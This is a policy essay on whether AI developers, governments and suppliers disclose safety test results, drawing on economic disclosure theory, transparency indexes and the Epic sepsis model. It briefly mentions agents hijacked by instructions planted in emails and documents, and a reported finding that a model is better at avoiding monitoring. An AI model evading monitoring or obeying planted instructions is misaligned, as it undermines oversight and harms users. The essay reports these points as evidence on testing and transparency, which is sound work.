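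People familiar with the matter told the magazine WIRED that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. That reported motive had little to do with security or trade secrets. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had already been very difficult under President Biden. NIST and its parent agency, the Commerce Department, declined to comment, so the explanation depends on WIRED's sources.

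Security would have justified withholding the 139 methods until the companies had repaired their systems, but it is hard to see how it could justify withholding the whole report. Someone running a Marathi-language service on Llama needed to know that Llama's safeguards were weaker in Marathi, and NIST could have said so without publishing any prompts. Company representatives attended the exercise, so the developers could have learned of the faults long before their customers did. The researchers also found some categories in NIST's testing framework too vague to be useful, and other testers using it would have benefited from knowing that.

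The federal government's voluntary scheme for testing advanced models before release has drawn similar criticism. In August 2026, Axios reported that the White House would not publish the scheme's updated framework. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, objected that outsiders would not learn which companies the scheme covered, who the testers were, which criteria they applied or what they concluded. Decisions to approve or refuse a model might then look like political rewards or punishments.

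Londoño writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation that is generally sceptical of regulation, and he relied on the Axios report for his account of the framework. He offers no evidence that any company received special treatment, but his argument about trust doesn't depend on it. A test meant to reassure the public can't do so if the public doesn't know what the model had to pass. He accepts that the government should withhold details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model. The companies under test presumably know the criteria already, so secrecy mainly hides them from independent researchers who might find them too weak.

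A government might argue that publishing its test criteria would reveal what its intelligence agencies fear most. That could justify hiding some thresholds for weapons tests, but not who did the testing or whether a model on sale had passed.

Confidential disclosure to a government can therefore leave the public with both the developer and the government withholding information. The European Commission's refusal to say when it heard about OpenAI's wiki incident is a small example. The Australian government, by contrast, released its emails about the Medicare portal to parliament. Whatever the law requires developers to report, legislators and courts need some way to make whoever receives the reports answer questions too.

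A government tester may also lack the power to require a review. If access is voluntary, as with the UK's AI Security Institute, a developer can stop submitting models. An agency that wants to test the next model then has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one, much as a private evaluator does.

### Contract terms that would make confidential review credible

The evaluator's contract can deal with many of these weaknesses. Most of the following terms come from the recommendations of Charnock and colleagues:

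- The evaluator has the final word on the report, and the developer can't block its publication.
- The developer has a fixed period in which to correct errors and request redactions on a short list of grounds.
- The evaluator states whether any redaction affects a conclusion.
- The evaluator gets the same access as employees who do similar work, and the developer explains any refusal.
- The evaluator discloses its financial and personal ties to the developer, and its payment doesn't depend on the findings.
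- Serious problems that management leaves unresolved go to the board or another oversight body, and exceptional ones to a government body.
- The developer won't sue evaluators for honest work within the agreed scope, and the evaluators keep their legal rights as whistleblowers.

The right to publish matters most, because it lets the evaluator reveal when the other terms fail. If a developer refuses access to its incident logs, the evaluator can tell readers, who will then trust the evaluation's conclusion less. Without the right to publish, even an evaluator with complete access may be unable to do anything if the developer ignores its findings.

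Escalation can partly substitute for publication when publishing would be dangerous, for instance because the developer hasn't yet fixed a serious weakness. METR's published account of its work at Anthropic described no formal procedure to follow if the company declined to fix a problem. This gap apparently did no harm there, since Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings, but it could matter a great deal at a developer under pressure to launch.

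The list doesn't specify who decides disputes over redactions. If the developer decides, the short list of grounds will soon grow, but the developer may hide documents rather than risk disclosure if the decision belongs to the evaluator. The two sides could name an independent referee in the contract and borrow the procedure that Margoni and King propose for trade secrets. The developer would have to show why each passage was sensitive, and the referee would give written reasons. A retired judge with technical advisers could probably settle most disputes within days, and the report could appear without the disputed passages in the meantime.

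Even if the contract keeps other information secret, the items on ISED's list could appear with every conclusion, except any item that would help an attacker or spoil the test.

Even good terms would need testing in practice. One sign that they work would be that unfavourable reports appear and developers still invite the same evaluators back. If every published report is favourable, either the industry is very safe or unfavourable reports are not being published.

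After an incident, such as an AI agent breaking into someone's website, investigators could also check whether evaluators had already found the weakness that caused it. If evaluators had missed it, they needed better access or more time. If they had found it and warned only the developer, investigators could ask why the developer hadn't fixed it and whether a public warning would have helped.

A developer's board could test the review before any incident by having someone plant 20 known faults in a copy of the monitoring system and asking the evaluators to examine it. If the evaluators found 15 and described them all in their draft, but the published report included only six, the board would know that the evaluators were good at finding faults and that redactions had removed most of their findings. The board could publish those three numbers without describing any of the faults. When Charnock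 and colleagues wrote in September 2026, embedded evaluators had worked at only two developers, far too few to estimate such figures for the industry.

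## Whether competition leads developers to publish

Developers decide whether to invite embedded evaluators, and many publish system cards voluntarily. If customers favoured companies that disclosed their test results, developers would have a commercial reason to disclose, and there would be less need for laws requiring it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published the classic versions of this argument in separate papers in 1981. They argued that buyers take silence as a bad sign, so every seller except the worst ends up disclosing.

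AI developers publish capability scores roughly as this argument predicts, but far fewer of them publish safety results.

### Why silence should count as bad news

Suppose many developers sell similar chatbots. Each has tested its chatbot and knows its quality score, which is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. Buyers see the score only if the seller publishes it, and they pay $1 for each point they expect the chatbot to have. A seller can withhold its score but can't lie about it, perhaps because customers could sue over a false one.

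If every seller withheld its score, buyers would expect the average score and pay $50. A seller with a score of 90 would lose $40 that way, so it publishes, as does everyone else above 50. Buyers now realise that the remaining sellers score between 0 and 50, and they offer only $25. Sellers with scores above 25 then publish too, and the price of a chatbot without a published score falls to $12.50, then $6.25, and so on. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a seller with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing.

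The argument that competition leads developers to publish assumes that publishing is free and that buyers know the seller has a result, care about what the test measured, and all work out what the seller's silence implies. Each of these assumptions is doubtful for AI safety tests.

### What keeps sellers silent

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure: what managers tell investors could also help competitors. For an AI developer, publishing test results might also delay a launch while staff finish the report, or increase the risk of lawsuits.

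Suppose publishing costs *c* and sellers with scores above some threshold *t* publish. The silent sellers' scores are then spread evenly between 0 and *t*, so buyers pay them the average, *t*/2. A seller exactly at the threshold gets *t* − *c* if it publishes and *t*/2 if it doesn't. These two amounts must be equal, so *t* = 2*c*.

If publishing costs $10, the lowest-scoring 20% of sellers stay silent and receive $10 each. A seller with a score of 18 would keep $8 if it published. The silent sellers' chatbots are worth $10 on average, so buyers aren't fooled. But buyers can't tell a score of 2 from a score of 18, which could matter a great deal if the score measures how often a chatbot leaks personal data.

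How many sellers a given cost deters from publishing depends on how much more buyers will pay for quality. Suppose they would pay at most $10 more for the safest chatbot than for the least safe one. If no seller publishes, buyers treat each chatbot as average, so the seller of the safest one could raise its price by only $5 by publishing. Any cost above $5 therefore keeps every seller from publishing. Buyers may also be willing to pay little extra for many kinds of safety, since a chatbot that helps a stranger plan a crime doesn't necessarily work any worse for the customer who pays for it.

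Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that a silent party may have nothing to disclose. Suppose publishing is free, but half of the sellers, chosen at random, have never tested their chatbots and can't prove that they haven't. Buyers can't assume the worst about a silent seller, because many silent sellers have average products and no results. The price of a chatbot without published results settles at about $41, so a seller whose chatbot scored 35 gets a higher price by staying silent.

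Out of every 100 sellers, 50 are untested and have an average quality of 50. About 21 others tested their chatbots, scored below 41 and hid the result, and their average quality is about 21. The 71 or so sellers that publish nothing therefore have an average quality of about 41. Sellers with low scores can pass as untested, so 41% of the sellers that have results withhold them even though publishing costs nothing.

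Some buyers may also infer nothing from a missing score, so they assume the chatbot is average and value it at 50. Let *a* be the share of such buyers, and suppose each seller meets one buyer at random, who pays what she thinks the chatbot is worth. A silent seller then receives 50 with probability *a* and *t*/2 otherwise.

The new threshold, *t*, is the score at which silence stops being more profitable than publishing. If the threshold and a seller's score were both zero, silence would be better by *c* + 50*a*, because the seller would save the cost *c* and get 50*a* from the trusting buyers. For each point that the score and the threshold rise together, the seller gets $1 more by publishing but only (1 − *a*)/2 more by staying silent, because only the sceptical buyers raise their offer, and they raise it by $0.50. The advantage of silence therefore shrinks by (1 + *a*)/2 per point and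 reaches zero when *t* = (*c* + 50*a*) ÷ ((1 + *a*)/2), which simplifies to *t* = (2*c* + 100*a*)/(1 + *a*).

When the cost is $10 and half of the buyers are trusting, the advantage of silence starts at $35 and falls by 75 cents per point, reaching zero at a threshold of 46.7. About 47% of sellers therefore stay silent, compared with 20% when every buyer is sceptical. The table gives the silent share for some other values.

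| Cost of publishing | No trusting buyers | A quarter trusting | Half trusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0% | 20% | 33% |
| $10 | 20% | 36% | 47% |
| $20 | 40% | 52% | 60% |

When 47% of sellers publish no score, their chatbots are worth about $23 on average, so a trusting buyer who pays $50 for one loses about $27. Sceptical buyers pay $23 and break even on average, but they see fewer published scores than they would if every buyer were sceptical.

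These causes of silence call for different remedies. A standard reporting form or some legal protection would reduce the cost of publishing. But in the example where half of the buyers are trusting, making publication free would cut the silent share only from 47% to 33%, while teaching every buyer to be sceptical would cut it to 20%. Neither change would do much about sellers who withhold results and pass as untested. To identify them, buyers need to know which tests each developer ran, which the public register described earlier would show.

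### How people read silence in an experiment

There is experimental evidence that people trust silent sellers too much. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had volunteers play a simple laboratory game. A sender had private information and could reveal it or keep quiet, and a receiver then had to act on whatever the sender had revealed.

Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling stopped before it was complete. Many receivers were too trusting when a sender kept quiet. Their actions matched their stated beliefs, which suggests that they misread the silence rather than just responding carelessly.

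The senders withheld more when they thought receivers would be more trusting, and on average their beliefs about receivers were accurate. A company that expects customers to overlook a missing safety score may therefore be right, and it can profit from that without deceiving anyone.

The receivers were insufficiently sceptical "in the absence of repeated feedback", so experience may help. Someone who buys repeatedly from a silent seller and quickly learns how good each purchase was may become more suspicious. AI customers rarely get such feedback on safety. A shop can use a chatbot for a year without discovering that it would leak order data to anyone who claimed to be staff. If the chatbot does leak data, the shop may not find out whether the developer knew about the flaw.

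A laboratory game can't show how many AI buyers are trusting. A bank with a procurement department may routinely ask for missing results, while someone who downloads a free app may not know that safety tests exist. An article on voluntary disclosure on VoxEU, a website where economists write about policy, concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". For AI, this could be as simple as a line in an app store stating that the developer has published no safety results.

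### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index shows

The transparency index by Wan and colleagues is the broadest comparison of what developers disclose. Companies get one point for each of 100 criteria they meet. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model itself; and 36 concern how people use it and what the company does after release. Only 14 criteria cover the model's capabilities, risks and safeguards, and not all of those require test results. A company could therefore score well overall while disclosing little about its tests.

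The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted reports on their own practices, the researchers assessed six others from public documents because they were important enough to include, and the remaining ten didn't take part. One company that declined said its team was too busy. Another said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for businesses that sell to other businesses, which is an odd reason because the three highest-scoring companies all sell to other businesses.

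Two researchers scored each company separately on every criterion and agreed 89.4% of the time. They then sent the results to the companies, which on average clarified, corrected or added information on about 19 criteria. The average score rose by almost ten points during this stage. Some gaps in disclosure evidently have more ordinary explanations than the ones economists give. The information may be scattered across a company's website, or nobody may have asked for it before.

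The fall in the average score, from 58 to about 40, is hard to interpret because the index changed so much between the two editions. Of the 100 criteria, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from old ones and only nine stayed the same. Some became stricter, such as the one on model capabilities. In 2024 a company could earn that point by describing its model's capabilities in very general terms, such as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. All 14 companies in the 2024 edition had also submitted their own reports, and a company that prepares its own report tends to score higher.

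Meta's case is better evidence of a real decline because the company submitted a report in both years and its score fell by 29 points. Stricter criteria could probably explain Amazon's two-point drop or Google's six-point drop, but they would have to lower Meta's score unusually sharply to explain its entire drop. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, but the company didn't submit a report in 2025, so some of the information it had previously provided may have been missing from its public documents.

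The difference between capability results and risk results is more useful for judging the economic argument because it doesn't depend on comparing years. Twelve of the 13 companies, all except the image company Midjourney, published capability results for their main model. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) had tested their model's risks before release and reported the results when it came out. Three companies published evidence of how well their safeguards worked.

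Unravelling seems to have worked for capabilities. A developer that released a language model with no benchmark scores would look as if it had something to hide, so even a company with mediocre scores publishes them. The companies and customers are the same for risk results, and adding a page of them to an existing report would take little staff time. Something else must explain why eight of the 12 companies with capability results had no risk results to show at launch.

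Wan and colleagues suggest that capability results help companies sell their models, while risk results could expose them to lawsuits from customers and others who are harmed. Disclosing risk results would then be costly and bring little reward. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it. The same pattern would appear if customers didn't know that safety results were missing, or if some companies had done no safety tests worth reporting. Nine of the 13 had published a list of the risks they considered, so most had at least thought about the subject.

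Competition may explain why companies that sell mainly to businesses score higher, since their customers are more likely to employ people who check suppliers. But these customers can also get results privately under contract, which reduces the pressure on developers to publish them. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs may also have found openness an inexpensive way to stand out from better-known rivals.

Five of the largest developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, ranked in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues think these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. If buyers punished companies for withholding results, as Grossman and Milgrom expected, a company in the middle would keep disclosing to distinguish itself from those below it.

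The index seems to have put some pressure on companies. An earlier study covered 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration they would protect their models from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies disclosed such measures, partly because the researchers' questions led some of them to publish new information. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures aren't a before-and-after comparison, but they suggest that developers can respond to a specific public question even when customers haven't asked it.

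### What 857 Chinese releases show

SemiAnalysis found an even lower rate of safety disclosure among Chinese developers. In its October 2026 count, it found safety results for only 31 of 857 releases (3.6%), nine of which had results by launch. The releases came from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun.

These figures depend on what the firm counted as a release. According to the Arabic news site Arab48, the 857 releases consisted of 741 models intended for products and 116 research models. The researchers searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for a number or substantive conclusion on topics such as harmful output, privacy or dangerous capabilities. They didn't count a result for a main model as a result for its other sizes and versions.

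That rule is reasonable, since a small version of a model may be easier to misuse than a large one. But it lowers the percentage for developers that release many versions. If a company releases a model in five sizes and publishes thorough safety results only for the largest, one release in five counts. The share of model families with a safety result may therefore be well above 3.6%. SemiAnalysis warned readers not to rank the companies on safety by these percentages, because the companies name and divide their versions differently.

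The count also begins in 2021, when the market for these models was much smaller and customers had less reason to ask for safety tests. A breakdown by year would show whether disclosure increased as competition grew. An increase would support the economic argument somewhat, even if the overall percentage remained low.

The timing of the results is harder to reconcile with that argument, because 22 of the 31 releases had no result until after launch. Developers that published safety results to win customers would want them ready for launch, when journalists compare the new model with its rivals and customers decide whether to switch. A race to release models may contribute to the delay. When a competitor is about to launch, a developer that waits three weeks for its safety report could lose customers, so stronger competition can discourage developers from publishing on time.

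DeepSeek says in its public documents that it conducts safety evaluations and red teaming, according to Arab48, but such a general statement leaves customers in much the same situation Dye described. They can't tell whether the developer has a bad result, a good one it didn't bother to publish, or no result for that model.

China also has test results that customers can't match to products. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, evaluated 15 models from three companies in July 2025. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT's tests have found high safety and security risks, but that the institute has anonymised most of the results. Anonymous results can warn customers about the industry as a whole, but they don't help safer developers win customers from less safe ones.

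Outside testers could change this by publishing results for named models. Z.AI reported no results on agent security for its GLM-5.2 model, so CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, measured it. The testers tried to hijack agents by planting malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. For each model, they selected the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks and recorded how often the agent carried out the attacker's task. A developer that expects someone else to publish such a figure has less to gain from withholding its own, whether or not customers are sceptical.

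Many developers don't have to worry about that, because outsiders lack the time to test hundreds of models. The Indian Express, citing SemiAnalysis, reports that no major Chinese developer had released an advanced text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. These tests are among the most expensive for outsiders to replace with their own.

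### Late results and what Western developers publish now

Google's Gemini 2.5, Meta's Llama 4 and xAI's Grok 3, all launched in 2025 by large Western developers, also failed the criterion for testing risks before release and reporting the results at launch. Google did publish some biological test results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, as described earlier, so Gemini 2.5 probably failed because the results came too late or covered too little.

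A late report still helps researchers and customers who haven't yet chosen a supplier. It helps much less if a company has already built its product around the model. The company may have rewritten its software and trained its staff by then, and only a very bad result would make it start again. Developers can therefore publish late without losing many of the customers an early warning would have put off.

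By October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published safety reports, system cards or model cards for some of their major launches, according to The Indian Express. A fair comparison with the Chinese developers would apply SemiAnalysis's rules to every size and version of the American models too. That would probably make the American developers look worse than a list of famous launches with long system cards does.

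The content of these documents also counts against the theory that companies hide whatever makes them look bad. OpenAI admitted that GPT-6 Astra is better at avoiding monitoring, and Anthropic reported a higher estimate of the risk from misalignment. Such disclosures are unlikely to attract customers by themselves, although a customer might trust a company more for its candour, and that reputation could be worth more than one good score.

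Developers may have reasons to publish besides attracting customers. They want to keep safety-minded employees and avoid trouble with regulators, and they may expect a bad finding to leak anyway. By 2026, laws in California and the EU also required some disclosures about risk. The best system cards therefore can't show how much developers would publish because of competition alone. The Chinese count may come closer to showing this because, according to SemiAnalysis, China's binding rules mainly govern applications and don't require developers to publish risk assessments based on what a model can do.

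### How to find out whether buyers punish silence

Nobody has yet shown whether AI customers pay less for a model because its safety results are missing. Prices alone aren't enough to tell. A developer that publishes no safety results may charge less because its model is weaker or because it is new to the market, and a famous one can charge more while publishing very little. Researchers would have to compare models with similar capabilities and prices, or find a case where only the disclosure changed.

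Safety results published after a model's launch can show whether customers treat silence as bad news. Suppose a model has been on sale for a month when its developer publishes average safety results, and nothing else about the model changes that week. If customers had been treating the silence as bad news, sales should rise, because an average result is better than they had feared. If sales don't move, either customers had already assumed the model was average or they don't care about safety results. One case would prove little, since publicity could also raise sales, but a few dozen would be informative.

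An online marketplace for AI models could run a cleaner test by showing a random half of its business customers the notice "The developer has published no safety results" beside each model it applies to. The other half would see the usual page. If orders for those models fell from 100 to 70 among customers who saw the notice, many of them must have overlooked the lack of results before. If orders stayed at 100, customers might already have taken it into account, or they might not care.

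To separate those two explanations, the marketplace could also vary how prominently it displays genuine bad results for other models. Customers who ignore a prominent bad score are unlikely to avoid a model because its score is missing. Teaching them what a missing score may mean would then achieve little, and the case for relying on competition would be very weak. But if customers abandon models with bad scores and keep buying from developers that don't publish theirs, the notice might be an inexpensive and effective remedy.

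Researchers could also test whether developers that don't publish safety results are hiding bad ones. They could draw 100 models at random from the 813 releases for which SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure, exclude any that are no longer available, and test the rest in the same way as the models with published results. If the undisclosed models did much worse, customers would have good reason to be suspicious of models without published results. If they did about equally well, the cost of publishing or inattention would better explain the missing results, and customers who avoided every developer that doesn't publish would be turning down many good models.

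## Whether disclosure to customers protects end users and affected persons

A developer that publishes no safety results may still show them to its customers, as several companies described in their Hiroshima reports. Suppliers can reasonably argue that this is enough. A hospital that buys a tool for predicting illness knows which patients it will use the tool on and what its staff will do when an alert appears. It has staff who can read a technical report, and it can refuse to sign a contract until it gets one. Its duty of care to patients also gives it a reason to act on poor results. It can change the tool's settings, retrain its nurses or buy something else, while a patient could do very little with an error rate.

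Disclosure to customers protects end users and affected persons only if the customer receives the test result that matters for its own use, someone there understands it, and the customer is free and willing to act on it. If safety also depends on what end users or affected persons do, the contract must let the customer warn them, and the customer must do so.

Failures at each step compound. Suppose 90% of customers receive a warning, 60% of those understand it, and half of those pass it on to their end users. Only 27% of customers (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5) would then have told their end users about the fault, even though the supplier could truthfully report that it had told nearly all its customers.

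### How the Epic Sepsis Model performed in hospitals

In sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to infection damages the organs. One in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't recognize sepsis while it is developing. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells health-record software, released a proprietary model that gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model is a statistical formula, much simpler than a chatbot, but the chain of people is the same. The hospital is the customer, the nurse or doctor is the end user, and the patient is the affected person.

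Epic reported an AUC ("area under the curve") of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1. Based on Epic's figures, a hospital could expect the model to rank about four out of five such pairs correctly.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations. The researchers excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened, and they found an AUC of only 0.63.

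A hospital can't tell from an AUC how many patients the model will miss, because that depends on the score that triggers an alert. According to Patient Safety Solutions, which publishes columns on hospital safety, the model in the study flagged 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 17% of other patients (a specificity of 83%). Out of 1,000 hospitalisations, about 70 would involve sepsis. The model would catch 23, miss 47 and raise about 158 false alarms, so staff would have to check roughly eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors may have recognised many of the missed cases without an alert, so these figures don't show how many patients came to harm.

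Epic and the researchers got such different results mainly because they defined sepsis differently. Epic counted cases using billing records, although hospitals bill for sepsis inconsistently. It also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics, which were also among the model's inputs. A model that raises a patient's score after a doctor prescribes antibiotics can do well in such a test, but the doctor gains nothing from the alert.

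Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that "Epic isn't wrong in their analysis" and that the disagreement was over definitions. This is a fair defence of Epic, but it doesn't help the suppliers' argument much. The result hospitals received was accurate by Epic's definition of a case but a poor guide to what they wanted to know. To notice the problem, someone at the hospital would have had to know that definition and realise why it mattered.

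Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes the researchers as blaming the growth of proprietary models for "an underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents". When the documents are confidential, each hospital has to find the same weakness by itself. If they had been published, one sceptical statistician could have warned every hospital.

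Other hospitals besides Michigan tested the same model and got AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Epic's figures were therefore achievable at some hospitals, but a particular hospital could not have known what to expect from any single figure, even one reported honestly.

### What changed after the 2021 study

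Epic released a second version in 2022. It fixed several of the faults that critics had found, and hospitals can now tune it to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. The new version performed better than the old one at every site. Epic's own tests at three sites had given AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, and this time its figures were a reasonable guide to the model's performance. The paper cites a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people from Epic as its source for those figures.

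The averages still conceal large differences between hospitals. The researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60% of the cases it could score in time:

| Health system | AUC | Score that triggers an alert | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases with no usable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
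| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have had fewer false alarms but missed many more patients. The researchers advise hospitals to validate the model locally before relying on it, but write that health systems commonly adopt such tools without doing so.

Nurses need to know that Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available, because the scores vary too much. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour and without a blood count, and the researchers excluded them. Counting those cases, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there instead of 60% (0.6 × 0.7). A nurse who doesn't know about Epic's advice might be reassured when no alert appears in the first hour. Hospitals can learn of the advice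 from Epic, but the study didn't examine whether the nurses knew about it.

In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study appeared in a leading medical journal, Epic counted 95 organisations with 731 hospitals using the new version and more than 100 organisations still using the original. Some of those still using the original may have tested it and found that it worked well enough for their patients. Others may not have had the staff or money to switch. Telling customers about a weakness doesn't guarantee that they will stop using the product.

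The suppliers' argument should work unusually well for hospitals, which employ clinicians and hold the records needed to test a model. Federal agencies also judge hospitals partly on their sepsis rates, so their interests roughly match those of their patients. A recruitment firm has much less reason to act on a test result that shows bias. If its software wrongly rejects a good applicant, the firm still fills the job and may never learn of the mistake.

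### The US list of facts about predictive tools

US regulators briefly required suppliers to give hospitals a standard set of information. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the standards that health-record software must meet for certification. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals and doctors who treat Medicare patients can lose money if they use uncertified software. ONC's HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, required developers of certified software to disclose 31 "source attributes" for each AI tool, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). The rule covered any tool that supports decisions using relationships learned from training data, which would normally include a sepsis model.

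The list covered the tool's purpose, its intended patients and staff, its known risks, its training data and how it had been validated on outside data, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The California Attorney General (2026) compared the list to a nutrition label. A list like this might have helped hospitals with Epic's first model, because a description of the training data could have revealed that sepsis cases were identified from billing records. But hospitals couldn't have learned from it how the model would perform on their own patients.

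Developers had to comply from 31 December 2024. On 29 December 2025, ONC proposed to drop the whole list, along with a requirement to manage the tools' risks. The final rule, HTI-5, appeared on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December. According to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), the rule removes the list, although ONC abandoned many of its other proposals after public comment and removed 14 of the 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had planned.

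ONC's reason was that developers had reported that most clinical users did not engage with the information, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). This is believable, since a doctor with a feverish patient won't open a list of 31 items, and a rule that produces documents nobody reads wastes money. But the evidence came from the companies that had to write the lists, and it partly concerns the wrong reader. A hospital needs only one pharmacist or data analyst to read the list before the hospital switches the tool on, and counting how many clinicians opened it would miss that benefit.

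The EHR Association (2026), which represents health-record vendors, welcomed the rule in general terms and was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations. Hospitals and clinicians objected that without standard disclosures they would have to vet AI themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). Hospitals would have had little reason to object if they could easily get this information by bargaining. Commenters on the rule also worried that vendors would start charging extra for things that certification used to require.

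Developers can still supply the list voluntarily, and hospitals can ask for it in their contracts. A large hospital group will probably get it, but a rural hospital with one IT manager may not know what to ask for. ONC has suggested it may return to AI oversight in a later rule, but it isn't clear that this would include new disclosure requirements.

### What federal agencies ask of language-model suppliers

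Few customers have more bargaining power than the US government. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies what to request when they buy a large language model, in OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Every request for bids must ask the supplier for:

- an acceptable use policy, which separates appropriate from inappropriate uses;
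- a model, system or data card;
- resources for end users, such as tutorials or developer guides;
- a way for end users to report unacceptable output, which can be as simple as an email inbox.

Developers commonly publish the first two anyway, so an agency that asks only for the minimum may learn little that isn't already public. An agency can ask for more if its planned use requires it, such as the results and methods of the supplier's bias tests, or scores that compare the model's accuracy on clear and ambiguous questions. The memorandum suggests that chatbots for the public may warrant such requests.

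The memorandum carries out an executive order against "woke AI", and all of these requests are meant to help agencies judge whether a model is truthful and politically neutral. If a benefits agency's chatbot sometimes revealed one claimant's address to another, that fault would have nothing to do with truthfulness or neutrality. The agency could ask about such faults under its other purchasing rules, but the memorandum's minimum list doesn't cover them.

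Agencies also have trouble getting results when they buy through a reseller, as they often do. OMB acknowledges that the information available then depends on the original developer's willingness to cooperate. It advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), where practicable. That advice is reasonable for weights, but it doesn't justify a supplier withholding a bias score.

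Agencies do have some means of enforcement. Under the memorandum, they should make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end a contract if the supplier refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. It also mentions sample contract terms that the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency, was developing.

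The most useful item for people who use a government chatbot is probably the reporting route, which lets them send complaints to the supplier. The memorandum doesn't require agencies to pass test results on to these users, so an agency could receive a supplier's full bias results and show the public none of them.

### How a contract can stop or permit a warning

Suppose a supplier tells a hospital in a confidential report that its emergency-room triage tool underrates heart attacks in women under 50. The tool misses 12% of them, compared with 4% for men of the same age. The contract includes this invented clause:

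> The customer shall not disclose the supplier's test results, or information derived from them, except to employees who need them for their work.

The hospital can tell its own nurses, but not the agency doctors who use the tool on night shifts, because they aren't employees. It also can't tell patients, or the hospital across town that uses the same product. Even a warning without figures would break the contract, since "be careful with younger women" is information derived from the results. The hospital could switch the tool off for younger women without explaining why, which would protect them but wouldn't help anyone at the other hospital.

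The law might override the clause in an emergency, but a nervous hospital lawyer would rather not rely on that. A better contract would settle the matter in advance:

> The customer may tell anyone who uses the system or is affected by it what errors it makes, how often and in what circumstances, and how to avoid harm. This permission does not cover source code, test questions or instructions for attacking the system. If a warning would reveal a security weakness that the supplier has not fixed, the customer must first give the supplier five days' notice, unless waiting would endanger someone.

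This wording would let the hospital warn the agency doctors and the patients. It may not cover the other hospital, so the contract should add other customers by name. The supplier keeps its test questions secret and gets a short time to fix security weaknesses.

A customer may stay silent even when its contract permits disclosure. Like a developer, the hospital may worry about lawsuits or about losing business to a competitor. The contract could therefore give the customer a deadline of, say, five working days to pass certain warnings to everyone who operates the system. If a reseller stands between the developer and the hospital, both contracts need the same terms, because a reseller can't grant permission that it doesn't have.

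Suppliers can reasonably object that they would write less candid reports if customers could repeat them. One solution is to divide the report. A short page for users would describe the errors and precautions, and the customer could copy it freely. A confidential annex would contain the methods and detailed analysis. Some suppliers would still try to put embarrassing figures in the annex, so the contract would have to require known error rates to appear on the page for users.

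### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers could compare what suppliers tell customers with how the model performs at the customers' sites. The 2026 sepsis study did this for four health systems, but these were large institutions with their own researchers, which are not typical customers. A better study would draw 50 hospitals at random, including small ones, record the figures each had received, and then measure the model's performance there.

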